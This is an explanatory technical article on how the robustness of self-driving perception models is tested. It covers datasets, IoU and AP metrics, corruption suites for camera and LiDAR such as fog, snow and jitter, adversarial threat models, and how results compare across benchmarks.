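# Testing the robustness of driving perception: perturbation types and measurement problems

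## What a robustness test of driving perception consists of

Driving perception is the part of a self-driving system that turns sensor readings into a description of the road, including what is nearby, how far away it is and where the lane runs. Neural networks now do most of this work, and a network that does it is called a *perception model*. A robustness test measures how much the model's performance drops when a researcher disturbs its input. The researcher measures the drop from *clean performance*, the model's score on the undisturbed test data. The disturbance, or *perturbation*, may alter the recorded image or scan, or the scene in front of the sensor. A *corruption* is a perturbation that is not tailored to the model, such as added fog or lost data, while an *adversarial attack* is designed to make the model fail.

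Perception errors usually affect later stages of the driving system. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025) point out in *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems* that planning and control software takes the perception model's output as direct input, with little or no human oversight in between.

### Sensors and tasks

A camera records colour, edges and lighting, which help to tell one kind of object from another, but it does not measure distance directly. LiDAR does, by sending out laser pulses in known directions and timing the echoes. It returns a set of 3D points, the *point cloud*, which are accurate to a few centimetres but sparse and without colour. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) gives LiDAR a typical range of 50 to 150 metres. Radar reaches 200 to 300 metres and also measures speed, but its returns are even sparser. Many cars carry several of these sensors because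 each sensor fails under different conditions.

Five tasks recur in the tests. In 2D object detection, the model draws a rectangle around each object in an image and names its class. In 3D object detection, it places a box in space, defined by seven numbers: three for the centre, three for length, width and height, and one for the heading. Semantic segmentation assigns a class such as road, person or wall to every pixel or LiDAR point. Lane detection finds the lane or its markings. Depth estimation predicts a distance for each pixel. A single image does not determine these distances, because a small car close by and a large one further off can fill the same pixels.

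### Four datasets

Most of the experiments reuse a few public datasets. KITTI, recorded in Karlsruhe and released in 2012, pairs LiDAR scans with images from forward-facing cameras and has 7,481 training and 7,518 test frames. nuScenes contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, recorded with six cameras, five radars and one LiDAR. Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2019) introduced Waymo Open in *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving*. It has 1,150 scenes, also 20 seconds each, from San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View, recorded with five cameras and five LiDARs. Cityscapes has camera images only. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes it as daytime street scenes from 50 cities, with 5,000 finely labelled images and 20,000 roughly labelled ones.

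"Clean" data is unperturbed, but it can include rain and night scenes. KITTI has neither, whereas Caesar and colleagues count rain in 19.4% of the labelled nuScenes frames and night in 11.6%. The lidar scans also differ in size. Sun and colleagues count an average of 34,000 points per frame in nuScenes, 120,000 in KITTI and 177,000 in Waymo Open, so a perturbation that deletes half the points is applied to very different amounts of data.

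### How a prediction becomes a number

The basic measure of agreement is *intersection over union* (IoU). For a predicted region A and a true region B,

$$\text{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

so that identical regions score 1 and disjoint ones 0. In semantic segmentation A is the set of pixels that the model labels as, say, road, and B the set that really are road. Averaging IoU over the classes gives *mIoU*. Every class has the same weight in that average, however few pixels it covers. In the baseline results of *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016), a network named FCN-32s reached 97.1% on road and 33.1% on wall, with an mIoU of 61.3% over 19 classes. A perturbation that cost this network 19 points of IoU on pedestrians, and nothing elsewhere, would lower its mIoU by a single point.

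Detection needs an extra step, because the evaluator must first decide which predicted box belongs to which labelled object. A predicted box with a partner is a true positive (TP), a predicted box without one is a false positive (FP), and a labelled object that no box matches is a false negative (FN). Then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

Each prediction also has a confidence value. Lowering the confidence cut-off keeps more boxes, so recall rises while precision usually falls, and plotting precision against recall at each cut-off gives a curve. *Average precision* (AP) is the area under that curve for one class, and *mAP* is the mean over classes. The exact calculation varies between benchmarks. KITTI's organisers moved from 11 sampled recall positions to 40 in October 2019, according to its rules page, cvlibs' *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*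 (2012, since updated). Caesar and colleagues discard the part of the curve where recall or precision is under 10%.

The largest difference between the 3D datasets lies in what counts as a match.

| Dataset | A predicted 3D box matches a labelled one if | Usual score |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 3D IoU exceeds 0.7 (cars) or 0.5 (pedestrians, cyclists) | AP per class |
| Waymo Open | IoU reaches 0.7 (vehicles) or 0.5 (pedestrians, cyclists) | AP, and AP weighted by heading accuracy |
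| nuScenes | the centres lie within 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 m on the ground plane, with AP averaged over the four limits | mAP and NDS |

*MmWave Radar and Vision Fusion for Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2021) gives the KITTI thresholds, and Waymo's *3d detection* gives those for Waymo Open. If a predicted box has the right size and heading but is shifted by a distance d along a side of length s, its IoU is (s − d)/(s + d). Sun and colleagues use typical sizes of 4.73 by 2.08 metres for a vehicle and 0.9 by 0.86 metres for a pedestrian. Under these thresholds, a vehicle box of that size stops matching after a shift of about 0.83 metres lengthways or 0.37 metres sideways, and a pedestrian box after about 0.3 metres. Under the loosest nuScenes limit, a box can be off by almost 4 metres and still match.

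Caesar and colleagues chose centre distance because a small positional error on a pedestrian or a bicycle can reduce the IoU to zero, so camera-only models, which locate objects less precisely, would score nothing on those classes. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) adds that sparse LiDAR often cannot support an exact estimate of an object's extent. The choice between centre distance and IoU can reverse the ranking of camera and LiDAR models on some classes.

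Centre distance alone ignores size and heading, so Caesar and colleagues also defined the *nuScenes detection score* (NDS):

$$\text{NDS}=\frac{1}{10}\Big[5\,\text{mAP}+\sum_{i=1}^{5}\big(1-\min(1,e_i)\big)\Big]$$

The five terms eᵢ are mean errors in position, size, heading, velocity and attributes (such as whether a pedestrian sits or stands), measured on boxes that match within 2 metres. In early results, PointPillars, a LiDAR model, and MonoDIS, a camera model, had nearly equal mAP on the test set, 30.5% and 30.4%. The errors of PointPillars were 0.52, 0.29, 0.50, 0.32 and 0.37, so the sum in the formula is 3.00 and the NDS is 45.3%. MonoDIS had a velocity error of 1.55 metres per second, so velocity added nothing to its sum, and its NDS was 38.4%. Because of the cap, a perturbation in a robustness test could double the velocity error of MonoDIS without changing that part of the score.

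### Four choices, followed through one scan

Every result in this field depends on four choices: the model, the dataset, the perturbation (the rule that generates it and its strength), and the score. A single LiDAR scan can illustrate them.

Suppose the model is PointPillars and the dataset is Waymo Open. Sun and colleagues store each scan as a *range image*, a grid whose rows are vertical angles and whose columns are horizontal angles, with the measured distance in each cell. The model converts the points into a map seen from above, made of columns about 0.33 metres wide, and predicts boxes on that map. On the undisturbed test scenes, Sun and colleagues' version reached a vehicle AP of 63.3 on the easier of Waymo's two difficulty levels. AP was 82.3 within 30 metres and 35.7 beyond 50 metres, so performance varies a good deal with distance even before the scenes are disturbed.

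Suppose the perturbation rule adds random error to each measured distance, with strength increasing in five steps. Benchmark designers call these steps *severity levels* and choose the values themselves, so level 3 in one benchmark need not match level 3 in another. A point 12 metres ahead of the sensor, 5 metres to the left and at the same height is 13 metres away. An error of 13 centimetres along the beam moves it to 12.12 metres ahead and 5.05 metres to the left. With columns 0.33 metres wide, a shift of this size moves the point into a neighbouring column a little less than half the time. The same noise would move points between columns less often in a model with a coarser grid and more often in one with a finer grid.

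The rule must also specify details that its name doesn't. For example, Waymo's scans include the strength of each echo and its *elongation*, which is how much the pulse is stretched. Sun and colleagues found that a weak, highly elongated echo strongly suggests dust, fog or rain. If a simulated fog moved points but left these two values unchanged, a model that uses them would receive a signal unlike real fog.

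In the last step, the researcher runs the model on the original scans and again on the altered ones, matches the boxes at an IoU of 0.7, and compares the two AP values over the whole test set. Both runs should use the original list of labels. Waymo's evaluation leaves out labelled objects that contain no LiDAR points, so if the perturbation deletes points and the researcher recomputes the list from the damaged scan, the evaluation drops cars that have lost all their points and doesn't penalize the model for missing them.

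### Average case and worst case

Robustness tests ask one of two questions, and the mathematics differs. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, wrote the average-case version for a classifier f, with inputs x and true labels y from a data distribution D, and corruptions c from a distribution C:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\Big]$$

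The test applies each corruption to the test data, measures accuracy, and averages over corruptions. Ideally, the distribution C reflects how often each corruption occurs in the world. The ImageNet-C benchmark instead gives its 15 corruption types equal weight, so the average reflects the benchmark's own mix of snow, blur and noise, which would not suit a city where it never snows.

The worst-case version comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Here S is the set of permitted perturbations δ, and L is a loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse:

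$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The attacker searches S for the most damaging change to each input separately. The size of S is the attacker's *budget*. Hendrycks and Dietterich instead write the adversarial case with the minimum over perturbations outside the probability, which means one perturbation for all inputs. Suppose there are two images and two permitted perturbations, where the first fools the model only on the first image and the second only on the second. Accuracy is 50% if both images must get the same perturbation, and zero if the attacker can choose one for each image.

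Both formulas suit a classifier that gives one answer per input, but a detector returns many boxes. For corruptions, testers therefore replace accuracy with AP. For attacks, they usually maximise a loss frame by frame and compute AP afterwards. This only approximates the worst-case AP, because the change that raises the loss most does not always ruin the most matches between predicted and labelled boxes.

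The average is also easier to measure than the worst case. A few hundred or a few thousand random samples give a decent estimate of the average, but sampling fails for the worst case. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing that failure. Computing the worst case exactly is usually infeasible too, so researchers run an attack and report the damage it does. The true worst case is at least that bad and may be much worse.

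### Threat models

A worst-case figure means little unless the researcher states the *threat model*, which is what the attacker may do. Carlini and colleagues divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

An attack's goal may be to cause any error (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack), such as making the model read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. For a detector, the natural goals are to make it miss a real object or report one that isn't there.

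An attacker's knowledge ranges from *white-box* access, where the attacker knows the network and all its parameters, to *black-box* access, where the attacker does not. In *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, Yan and Yin (2025) divide black-box attackers into those who query the model and see its confidence values, those who see only its final decision, and those who build the attack on a different model and hope that it transfers. Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box tests, reasoning that a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, though the reverse does not hold.

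The budget limits the attacker's capabilities. For images, researchers mostly state it as a *norm*, a measure of the size of the perturbation δ. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes, and the ℓ0 norm is the number of values changed. A nuScenes image has 1600 by 900 pixels, or 1.44 million. An ℓ∞ budget of 8 brightness levels out of 255 lets the attacker change all of them by an amount that people hardly notice. A limit of 14,400 altered pixels lets the attacker choose any colour for 1% of the image, the area of a 120-by-120 sticker. For point clouds, the budget may limit how far each point can move or how many points the attacker can add or remove.

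All of this assumes a *digital attack*, in which the attacker changes the recorded data directly. A *physical attack* changes the world before the sensor records it, for instance with stickers on a traffic sign, and has to keep working as distance, angle and light change. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm budgets match real threats poorly, but hold that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic threat models. That seems too strong for driving. An attacker with a sticker and no access to the car's computer cannot change every pixel, so a model could fail the digital test and still classify the sign correctly. Carlini and colleagues also doubt that many people have a financial motive to attack self-driving cars. Their other reason for such tests, that attacks are a way to search for rare failures that random trials would miss, applies better to driving.

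### How the two lines met in driving

Driving research inherited both formulas because two separate communities began working on it. Work on adversarial examples took off in image classification after 2013, and by 2019 researchers had attacked traffic signs with stickers and LiDAR with physical attacks. Corruption benchmarks took their present form with ImageNet-C. In the same year, *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) applied its 15 corruptions and five severity levels to detection for driving and specified that they should not be used in training. *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* (2022) extended the idea to LiDAR. Song, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, describe a later set of 27 corruptions for cameras and LiDAR, applied to KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo Open, and *Towards robust multimodal 3D object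 detection via visual foundation models* (2026) still uses the KITTI and nuScenes versions. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) argued that the two communities were working on essentially the same problem, since a model's error rate in random noise roughly predicts how close the nearest adversarial example lies. The overlap is only partial, because in the same experiments training on adversarial examples helped against many corruptions but made performance in fog and under altered contrast significantly worse. The vocabulary has blurred as well. Yan and Yin list ImageNet-C among black-box attacks, although its corruptions are the same for every model.

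## Noise, blur and weather

Corruption tests for driving follow a method that Hendrycks and Dietterich set out for ImageNet-C. The designer chooses corruption types, writes a program to produce each one, sets five severity levels per type and applies the programs only to validation images. ImageNet-C has 15 types in four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital damage), so every image has 75 corrupted versions. Effects that vary in reality also vary in the test; each image gets its own fog pattern, for example. Hendrycks and Dietterich allow training on other distortions, including other kinds of noise, but discourage training on the 15 types and want anyone who does so to state it clearly. The 15 types have to represent corruptions that are not on the list, and a model trained on them could score well without becoming more robust to any others. Earlier experiments had shown that training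 on one type of blur does not prepare a network for other types.

### Cityscapes-C

The first driving version was Cityscapes-C, which *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* built in 2019 from the Cityscapes validation images, with four extra corruptions set aside for tuning. Faster R-CNN, then a standard 2D detector, had an AP of 36.4 on the clean images and averaged 12.2 over all corruptions and levels, a third of its clean score. A detector of the same design kept half its score on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs scored in the same way. The paper suggests that the many small objects in Cityscapes explain the larger drop, which seems plausible.

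Detectors with larger backbones (the part of the network that extracts features) did better on corrupted images, mostly because they were already better on clean ones. On COCO, the largest backbone added 5.0 points of AP on clean images and 5.2 on corrupted ones. These detectors are long out of date, but the programs that corrupted the images are still in use.

### Damaging a camera image

Noise perturbations change pixel values individually. Gaussian noise, which imitates a sensor in low light, adds a random number drawn from a bell curve to each colour value and clips the result to the permitted range. With a standard deviation of 20 brightness levels, a value of 120 ends up between 100 and 140 about two times in three. Impulse noise, which imitates bit errors, sets a few randomly chosen values to the minimum or maximum, producing bright and dark specks.

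Blur programs replace each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The shape of the neighbourhood, called the *kernel*, determines the kind of blur. A disc imitates an out-of-focus lens, and a short line imitates movement. If a distant pole is three pixels wide and a 15-pixel line runs across it, the pole contributes at most three of the 15 values in any average, so its contrast with the background falls to a fifth. A lorry 300 pixels wide loses contrast only near its edges. This is one reason to expect blur to reduce accuracy more on datasets with many small objects.

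JPEG compression divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the weights of those patterns. Fine detail disappears first, and at strong settings the block edges become visible. Hendrycks and Dietterich stored all their test images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so the images with Gaussian noise also contain a little compression damage.

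Fog is the weakest of the image programs for driving. ImageNet-C draws it with the *diamond-square algorithm*, a method for generating cloud-like textures. The algorithm sets values at the corners of a square, gives the midpoint their average plus a random offset, and repeats this on smaller and smaller squares with smaller and smaller offsets. The program then blends the texture into the picture. Distance plays no part, so a bumper five metres away gets as much haze on average as a lorry 100 metres away. The usual physical model does depend on the distance d:

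$$I = J\,e^{-\alpha d} + A\,\big(1-e^{-\alpha d}\big)$$

where J is the clear pixel value, A the brightness of the fog and α the attenuation per metre. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* used a separate dataset for this, Foggy Cityscapes, with α at 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02. At 0.02, an object 10 metres away keeps 82% of its contrast and one 100 metres away keeps 14%.

### Damaging a LiDAR scan

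Most of these image-corruption programs have no direct LiDAR counterpart, since a point cloud has no pixels to smear or compress. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Robo3D*, therefore defined eight new corruptions at three levels (light, moderate and heavy). They applied them to validation scans from KITTI, SemanticKITTI (which adds a class label to every point in KITTI scans), nuScenes and Waymo Open, and tested 34 models. Three of the eight corruptions delete beams or points and belong with missing data. The other five change a point's coordinates (x, y, z), reduce its echo strength (i) or remove the point.

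The program for motion blur is the simplest and crudest. It adds an independent random offset, with standard deviation σ, to each coordinate of each point. This is a reasonable test of ranging noise, but the program's name is misleading because real motion shifts neighbouring points almost together. If a LiDAR turns ten times a second on a car driving at 15 metres per second, the car travels 1.5 metres during one turn, which skews an uncorrected scan. But the LiDAR records two neighbouring points one degree apart within 0.3 milliseconds of each other, during which the car moves 4 millimetres, so a flat door stays flat. With σ at 0.2 metres, the program typically moves the same two points about 28 centimetres relative to each other along each axis, which turns the door into a cloud of points.

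Crosstalk happens when a LiDAR picks up pulses from another car's LiDAR. The program simulates it by adding large noise to all four values of a random share of the points. Real crosstalk puts false points mainly between the two sensors, whereas the simulated ones scatter around the original points. For wet ground, the program first finds the road surface, from labels or by fitting a plane. It then computes how much of the echo remains under a film of water 0.2 (light), 1.0 (moderate) or 1.2 (heavy) millimetres deep, and deletes the ground points whose echo falls below the sensor's noise floor. The increase in depth from light to moderate is four times the increase from moderate to heavy.

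To simulate snow, the program scatters flakes at random over a flat plane, with a density set by the snowfall rate. For each beam, it calculates how much of the beam's width each flake blocks, accounting for flakes hidden behind others, and adjusts the measurement to match. A beam that gets past most flakes returns a dimmer echo from the original object, while one that hits a flake squarely can return an echo from the flake instead.

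Fog works in a similar way, and Kong and colleagues give its formulas. For a point at distance R, the program computes two competing echoes, one from the object and one from the fog:

$$i_{\text{hard}}=i\,e^{-2\alpha R},\qquad i_{\text{soft}}=i\,\frac{R^{2}}{\beta_0}\,\beta\,i_{\text{tmp}}$$

The exponent has a factor of 2 because the light crosses the fog twice. In the second formula, β measures how strongly fog scatters light back, β₀ is the reflectivity of the object, and i_tmp is the relative strength of the fog's echo at its peak. The factor R² cancels the weakening with distance already included in the recorded i. If the fog's echo is stronger than the object's, the program moves the point to where the fog returned the light. Otherwise, it leaves the point in place and reduces its echo to i_hard.

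In this example, dense fog has α = 0.06, which corresponds to a visibility of about 50 metres, and two points both have i = 100 in clear air. The product β·i_tmp/β₀ is 0.0001 per square metre, a value chosen for illustration.

| Distance | Object echo | Fog echo | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 100 × e^(−1.2) ≈ 30 | 100 × 100 × 0.0001 = 1 | point stays, dimmed |
| 50 m | 100 × e^(−6) ≈ 0.25 | 100 × 2,500 × 0.0001 = 25 | false point replaces it |

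With these numbers the switch comes at about 24 metres. A car beyond that disappears, and the model receives false points in its place.

Both echoes in the formulas are proportional to i, so i drops out of the comparison if the tester uses one β₀ for every object. A reflective road sign and a dark tyre at the same distance then disappear together, although in real fog the sign's echo would stay stronger than the fog's for longer. Kong and colleagues set the severity level through β alone (0.008, 0.05 or 0.2) and draw α at random from the same six values between 0 and 0.06 at every level. In real fog, the same droplets weaken the object's echo and produce the fog's own echo, but here a "heavy" fog has a one-in-six chance of not weakening the object's echo at all.

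### How the suites differ

Researchers regularly use three other suites for 3D detection. Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, created the 27 corruptions that Song and colleagues describe. They cover weather, sensor noise, motion, damage to single objects and misalignment between sensors. *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* has 25 for LiDAR, some of which bend or stretch objects. Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiCorrupt*, chose ten for *fusion models*, which combine camera and LiDAR data. Outside this line of work, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, collected 38 kinds of image perturbation from the literature and tested 32 on two driver-assistance tasks.

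| Suite | Base data | Damaged input | Types and levels | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes-C | Cityscapes | camera | 15 types, 5 levels | 2D detectors |
| *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* | KITTI | LiDAR | 25 types, 6 levels (one is clean) | 8 detectors |
| Dong and colleagues | KITTI, nuScenes, Waymo Open | camera, LiDAR | 27 types, 5 levels | camera, LiDAR and fusion detectors |
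| Kong and colleagues | KITTI, SemanticKITTI, nuScenes, Waymo Open | LiDAR | 8 types, 3 levels | 34 detectors and segmentation models |
| Beemelmanns and colleagues | nuScenes | camera, LiDAR | 10 types, 3 levels | 5 fusion detectors |
| Lambertenghi and colleagues | Virtual KITTI, two driving simulators | camera | 32 types, 5 levels | 1 segmentation, 1 lane-keeping model |

Dong et al. and Kong et al. both call their test sets KITTI-C and nuScenes-C, but the sets have different corruptions and levels, so a "nuScenes-C score" means little unless the reader knows whose set was used. The count of 1,122,150 examples in the 25-corruption suite includes the clean version of each of the 7,481 scans once per corruption type. Only 935,125 of the examples are corrupted scans.

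Severity levels differ even where the suites share a physical unit. Beemelmanns and colleagues set snowfall in *MultiCorrupt* at 5, 35 and 70 millimetres per hour. Kong and colleagues use 0.5, 1.0 and 2.5 in *Robo3D*, and Dong and colleagues use five rates from 0.20 to 7.29. If all these rates are in millimetres per hour, the heaviest snow in *Robo3D* is lighter than the lightest in *MultiCorrupt*. Dong and colleagues also used one simulator to generate LiDAR snow for nuScenes and another for KITTI and Waymo Open, so the same rate may not have the same effect on all three datasets.

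Jitter settings are also inconsistent. On nuScenes, Kong and colleagues use σ = 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 metres, while Beemelmanns and colleagues use 0.06, 0.10 and 0.13, the values *Robo3D* uses for Waymo Open. Within *Robo3D*, light jitter is 0.20 metres on SemanticKITTI and 0.04 on KITTI, though the scans come from the same type of sensor.

Lambertenghi and colleagues set their perturbation levels by eye. They strengthened each perturbation until they could no longer understand the scene, took the setting just before that point as the maximum, and divided the range into five equal steps. This at least ties the top level to what a person can still make out, though another person might have stopped elsewhere. They also dropped zoom blur because it took 95.6 milliseconds per frame and their simulators allowed only 33.3.

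*MultiCorrupt* takes more care than the others to give the LiDAR and the camera the same fog. Beemelmanns and colleagues define fog by visibility (300, 150 and 50 metres) and convert the LiDAR fog parameters into image parameters. Without this matching, a fusion model could pass a fog test by relying on the sensor with the thinner fog.

### Which corruptions hurt which models

The largest contrast is between sensors. Dong and colleagues found camera-only models extremely vulnerable to image corruptions and fusion models more robust. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* reprints figures on their nuScenes-C. BEVFormer, a camera model, has an mAP of 41.65 on clean data and 5.73 in snow. CenterPoint, a LiDAR model, drops from 59.28 on clean data to 55.90 in snow and 43.78 in fog. Across all models, however, Dong and colleagues rank motion corruptions as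 the most threatening, because every model's performance dropped significantly under them. CenterPoint fell to 11.02 when the testers disturbed the correction for the car's own movement. BEVFormer still had an mAP of about 20 under motion corruptions, so snow hurt it more.

Across the eight LiDAR detectors in the 25-corruption suite, the average loss on cars was 11.01 points of AP. Snow reduced AP by 45.64 points, rain by 26.45 and fog by only 1.88. The rain figure looks like an artefact because it stays between 25 and 27 points at all five severity levels, while nearly every other corruption does more damage as it gets stronger. *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* suggests that the cause may be the many KITTI points whose recorded echo strength is zero, which could produce a fixed loss regardless of how heavy the rain is. The suite's ranking of rain above sensor noise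 is therefore unreliable. Part of the snow loss may have the same cause, since snow comes from the same simulator and starts at almost the same loss, 26.86 points at level 1, before rising to 67.48 at level 5.

The designs differed more clearly when the noise was on the points of the objects themselves. Gaussian noise of this kind lowered the AP of PointRCNN, which works on raw points, by 17.62 points, and that of PV-RCNN, which combines points with a grid, by 20.48. Most detectors that work only on *voxels*, the cells of a 3D grid, lost less, probably because a slightly shifted point often stays in its cell. VoTr-SSD lost only 4.72, but BtcDet, also a voxel model, lost 17.05. BtcDet refines its boxes in a second stage. Two-stage detectors lost 14.42 points of AP on average, against 9.09 for one-stage detectors, perhaps because the second stage depends on poor first guesses.

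Kong and colleagues similarly concluded that segmentation models that flatten the scan into a 2D picture are less robust than those that use points or voxels. Their score is a model's total error as a percentage of the error of a baseline, MinkUNet. The conclusion holds up well on SemanticKITTI, where two versions of RangeNet++, which works on a range image, score 136 and 131, while KPConv, which works on points, scores 99.5.

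This pattern only partly holds on nuScenes. CENet, another range-image model, scores 71 in fog, 64 in snow and 53 under crosstalk, all much better than the baseline, but does badly under jitter at 157. GFNet, which also relies on 2D projections, has twice the baseline's error under crosstalk on SemanticKITTI (199) but less than half of it on nuScenes (45). Its jitter score rises from 62 on SemanticKITTI to 153 on nuScenes. The settings probably explain some of these differences, since the crosstalk program at its heaviest level disturbs 1% of the points on SemanticKITTI and 12% on nuScenes. The scores also depend on the baseline, MinkUNet. If it does very badly under a corruption, every other model looks good. Claims that one way of representing the scan is more robust should specify the dataset.

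In the same experiments, detectors held up better under jitter and crosstalk, while segmentation models held up better in fog, in snow and on wet ground. A detector can still place a box when some of the points inside it have moved, but a segmentation model has to label each point. Scoring may partly explain the segmentation results in fog and snow, since Kong and colleagues exclude the false points these create from the segmentation score. However, they also exclude crosstalk points, and crosstalk still hurt segmentation. Segmentation models did better under jitter with larger grid cells, as one would expect. Detectors did better with smaller cells under every corruption, including jitter, so the gain in detail mattered at least as much as the extra points that crossed into neighbouring cells.

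How fusion models combine their sensors mattered more for robustness than their clean scores. The five models that Beemelmanns and colleagues tested had clean NDS scores between 69 and 73. In fog, CMT kept 80.6% of its score and DeepInteraction kept 58.3%, so the gap between them grew from 4 NDS points to more than 18. DeepInteraction mixes image and LiDAR features early, so damage to one sensor's data affects both sets of features. CMT keeps them separate for longer, and its developers trained it with one sensor missing at random. Beemelmanns and colleagues did not train a version without missing sensors, so it remains unclear whether the training or the separation made the difference. They also describe jitter as exceptionally harmful to TransFusion, which makes its first guesses from the point cloud alone. Their table only weakly supports this, since TransFusion kept 82.6% of its score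 under jitter, compared with 84.1% for CMT.

Lambertenghi and colleagues show how much a ranking of corruptions depends on the task. They ran SegFormer, a segmentation model, on computer-generated street scenes, where it had a mean IoU of 0.66 on clean images. They also ran DAVE-2, a network that turns camera images directly into steering and throttle commands, on ten tracks in each of two simulators.

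| Perturbation | SegFormer, mean IoU | DAVE-2, tracks completed (Udacity) | DAVE-2, tracks completed (Donkey Car) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.43 | 86% | 98% |
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Motion blur | 0.63 | 84% | 94% |
| JPEG artefacts | 0.59 | 66% | 98% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |

Impulse noise was among the worst perturbations for segmentation but close to harmless for lane keeping. Snow was close to harmless for segmentation. It was among the worst perturbations for lane keeping in one simulator but had almost no effect in the other. Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute this difference to how the simulators model the car's movement. But they also trained DAVE-2 separately in each simulator, so the two networks may have learned to rely on different parts of the image.

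### Scores in 2026

Recent papers report much smaller losses. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models*, from September 2026, presents RoboDistill, a fusion model built around the Segment Anything Model (SAM). SAM is a large image network trained on 11 million pictures. The figures below are for the largest version, on the test sets of Dong and colleagues, averaged over the five levels.

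| Condition | KITTI-C, car AP | nuScenes-C, mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 88.11 | 70.52 |
| Snow | 85.50 | 69.00 |
| Rain | 86.81 | 68.77 |
| Fog | 85.82 | 68.00 |
| Gaussian noise, LiDAR | 81.12 | 59.90 |
| Gaussian noise, camera | 84.08 | 67.90 |
| Motion blur | 86.56 | 68.91 |
| Moving objects | 53.22 | 58.94 |

In snow, RoboDistill keeps 97% of its clean score on KITTI-C and 98% on nuScenes-C. RoboFusion, an earlier model from the same group, was already close, with 85.29 AP in snow on KITTI-C. By these figures, fusion models have nearly solved simulated weather but not motion. The paper's row of results for errors in correcting the car's own movement is best left out because it appears to contain a copying error. It lists the same scores on both datasets for RoboFusion and all three versions of RoboDistill, although KITTI-C is scored by AP on cars and nuScenes-C by mAP over ten classes.

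The weather scores also come from a model that had been trained on the test's corruption types. As *RoboFusion* (2024) notes, Dong and colleagues corrupted only the validation data and left the training data clean, in line with the ImageNet-C recipe. The RoboDistill team, however, pretrained its image encoder to restore driving images damaged with corruption types from the same suite, at levels 1 to 5. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to rule out this kind of training and asked for it to be stated openly where it was used, which the RoboDistill team does.

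On KITTI-C, AP in rain was 56.76 with the original SAM encoder and 86.81 with the pretrained one. On nuScenes-C, mAP in rain rose only from 66.21 to 68.77. The pretraining gave the encoder driving images as well as corrupted ones, so either or both could explain the gains. A third encoder, pretrained only on clean driving images, would show how much of the 30-point gain on KITTI-C came from training on the corruptions used in the test.

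## Darkness, glare and shadow

Darkness and glare affect an image as the camera captures it, but most robustness tests change the lighting in the finished image. This takes little effort and works on any dataset. The alternatives are to render a scene in a simulator with a lower sun or different lamps, or to record real roads at night.

### Darkening a finished image

The simplest darkening program multiplies every pixel value I, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), by a factor s below 1. A gamma program raises the value to a power γ above 1. *DelowlightSplat* (2026), a paper on 3D reconstruction, applies both:

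$$I' = s\,I^{\gamma}$$

With γ = 2 and s = 1, a bright pixel at 0.8 drops to 0.64 and a dark one at 0.2 drops to 0.04, so dark areas lose proportionally more. A program that lowers contrast moves every pixel value towards the image's mean, which makes objects harder to tell from their background without changing the overall brightness.

For driving, *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) applies such changes to nuScenes images, in another test set called nuScenes-C. Its "Dark" corruption multiplies stored pixel values by 0.5, 0.4 or 0.3, and its "Bright" corruption raises brightness by 0.2, 0.4 or 0.5. Even the darkest setting reduces light much less than nightfall does. Cameras store brightness on a curve, with the stored value roughly equal to the light raised to the power 1/2.2, so multiplying stored values by 0.3 corresponds to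 about 7% of the original light. A lamplit street gets thousands of times less light at night than by day.

Even so, some models did very badly. The smallest version of BEVerse, a camera model, kept only 12% of its clean score in the dark. DETR3D, with a slightly lower clean score, kept about 65%, judging by the error ratios in the same paper. The IoU of CVT, which marks vehicles on a map seen from above, dropped from 0.348 to 0.275 in bright images and 0.200 in dark ones. Scaling pixel values by itself removes little information, because reversing it restores nearly the same picture. A model that fails under pure scaling therefore fails mostly because the brightness is unfamiliar.

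### Why a darkened day is not night

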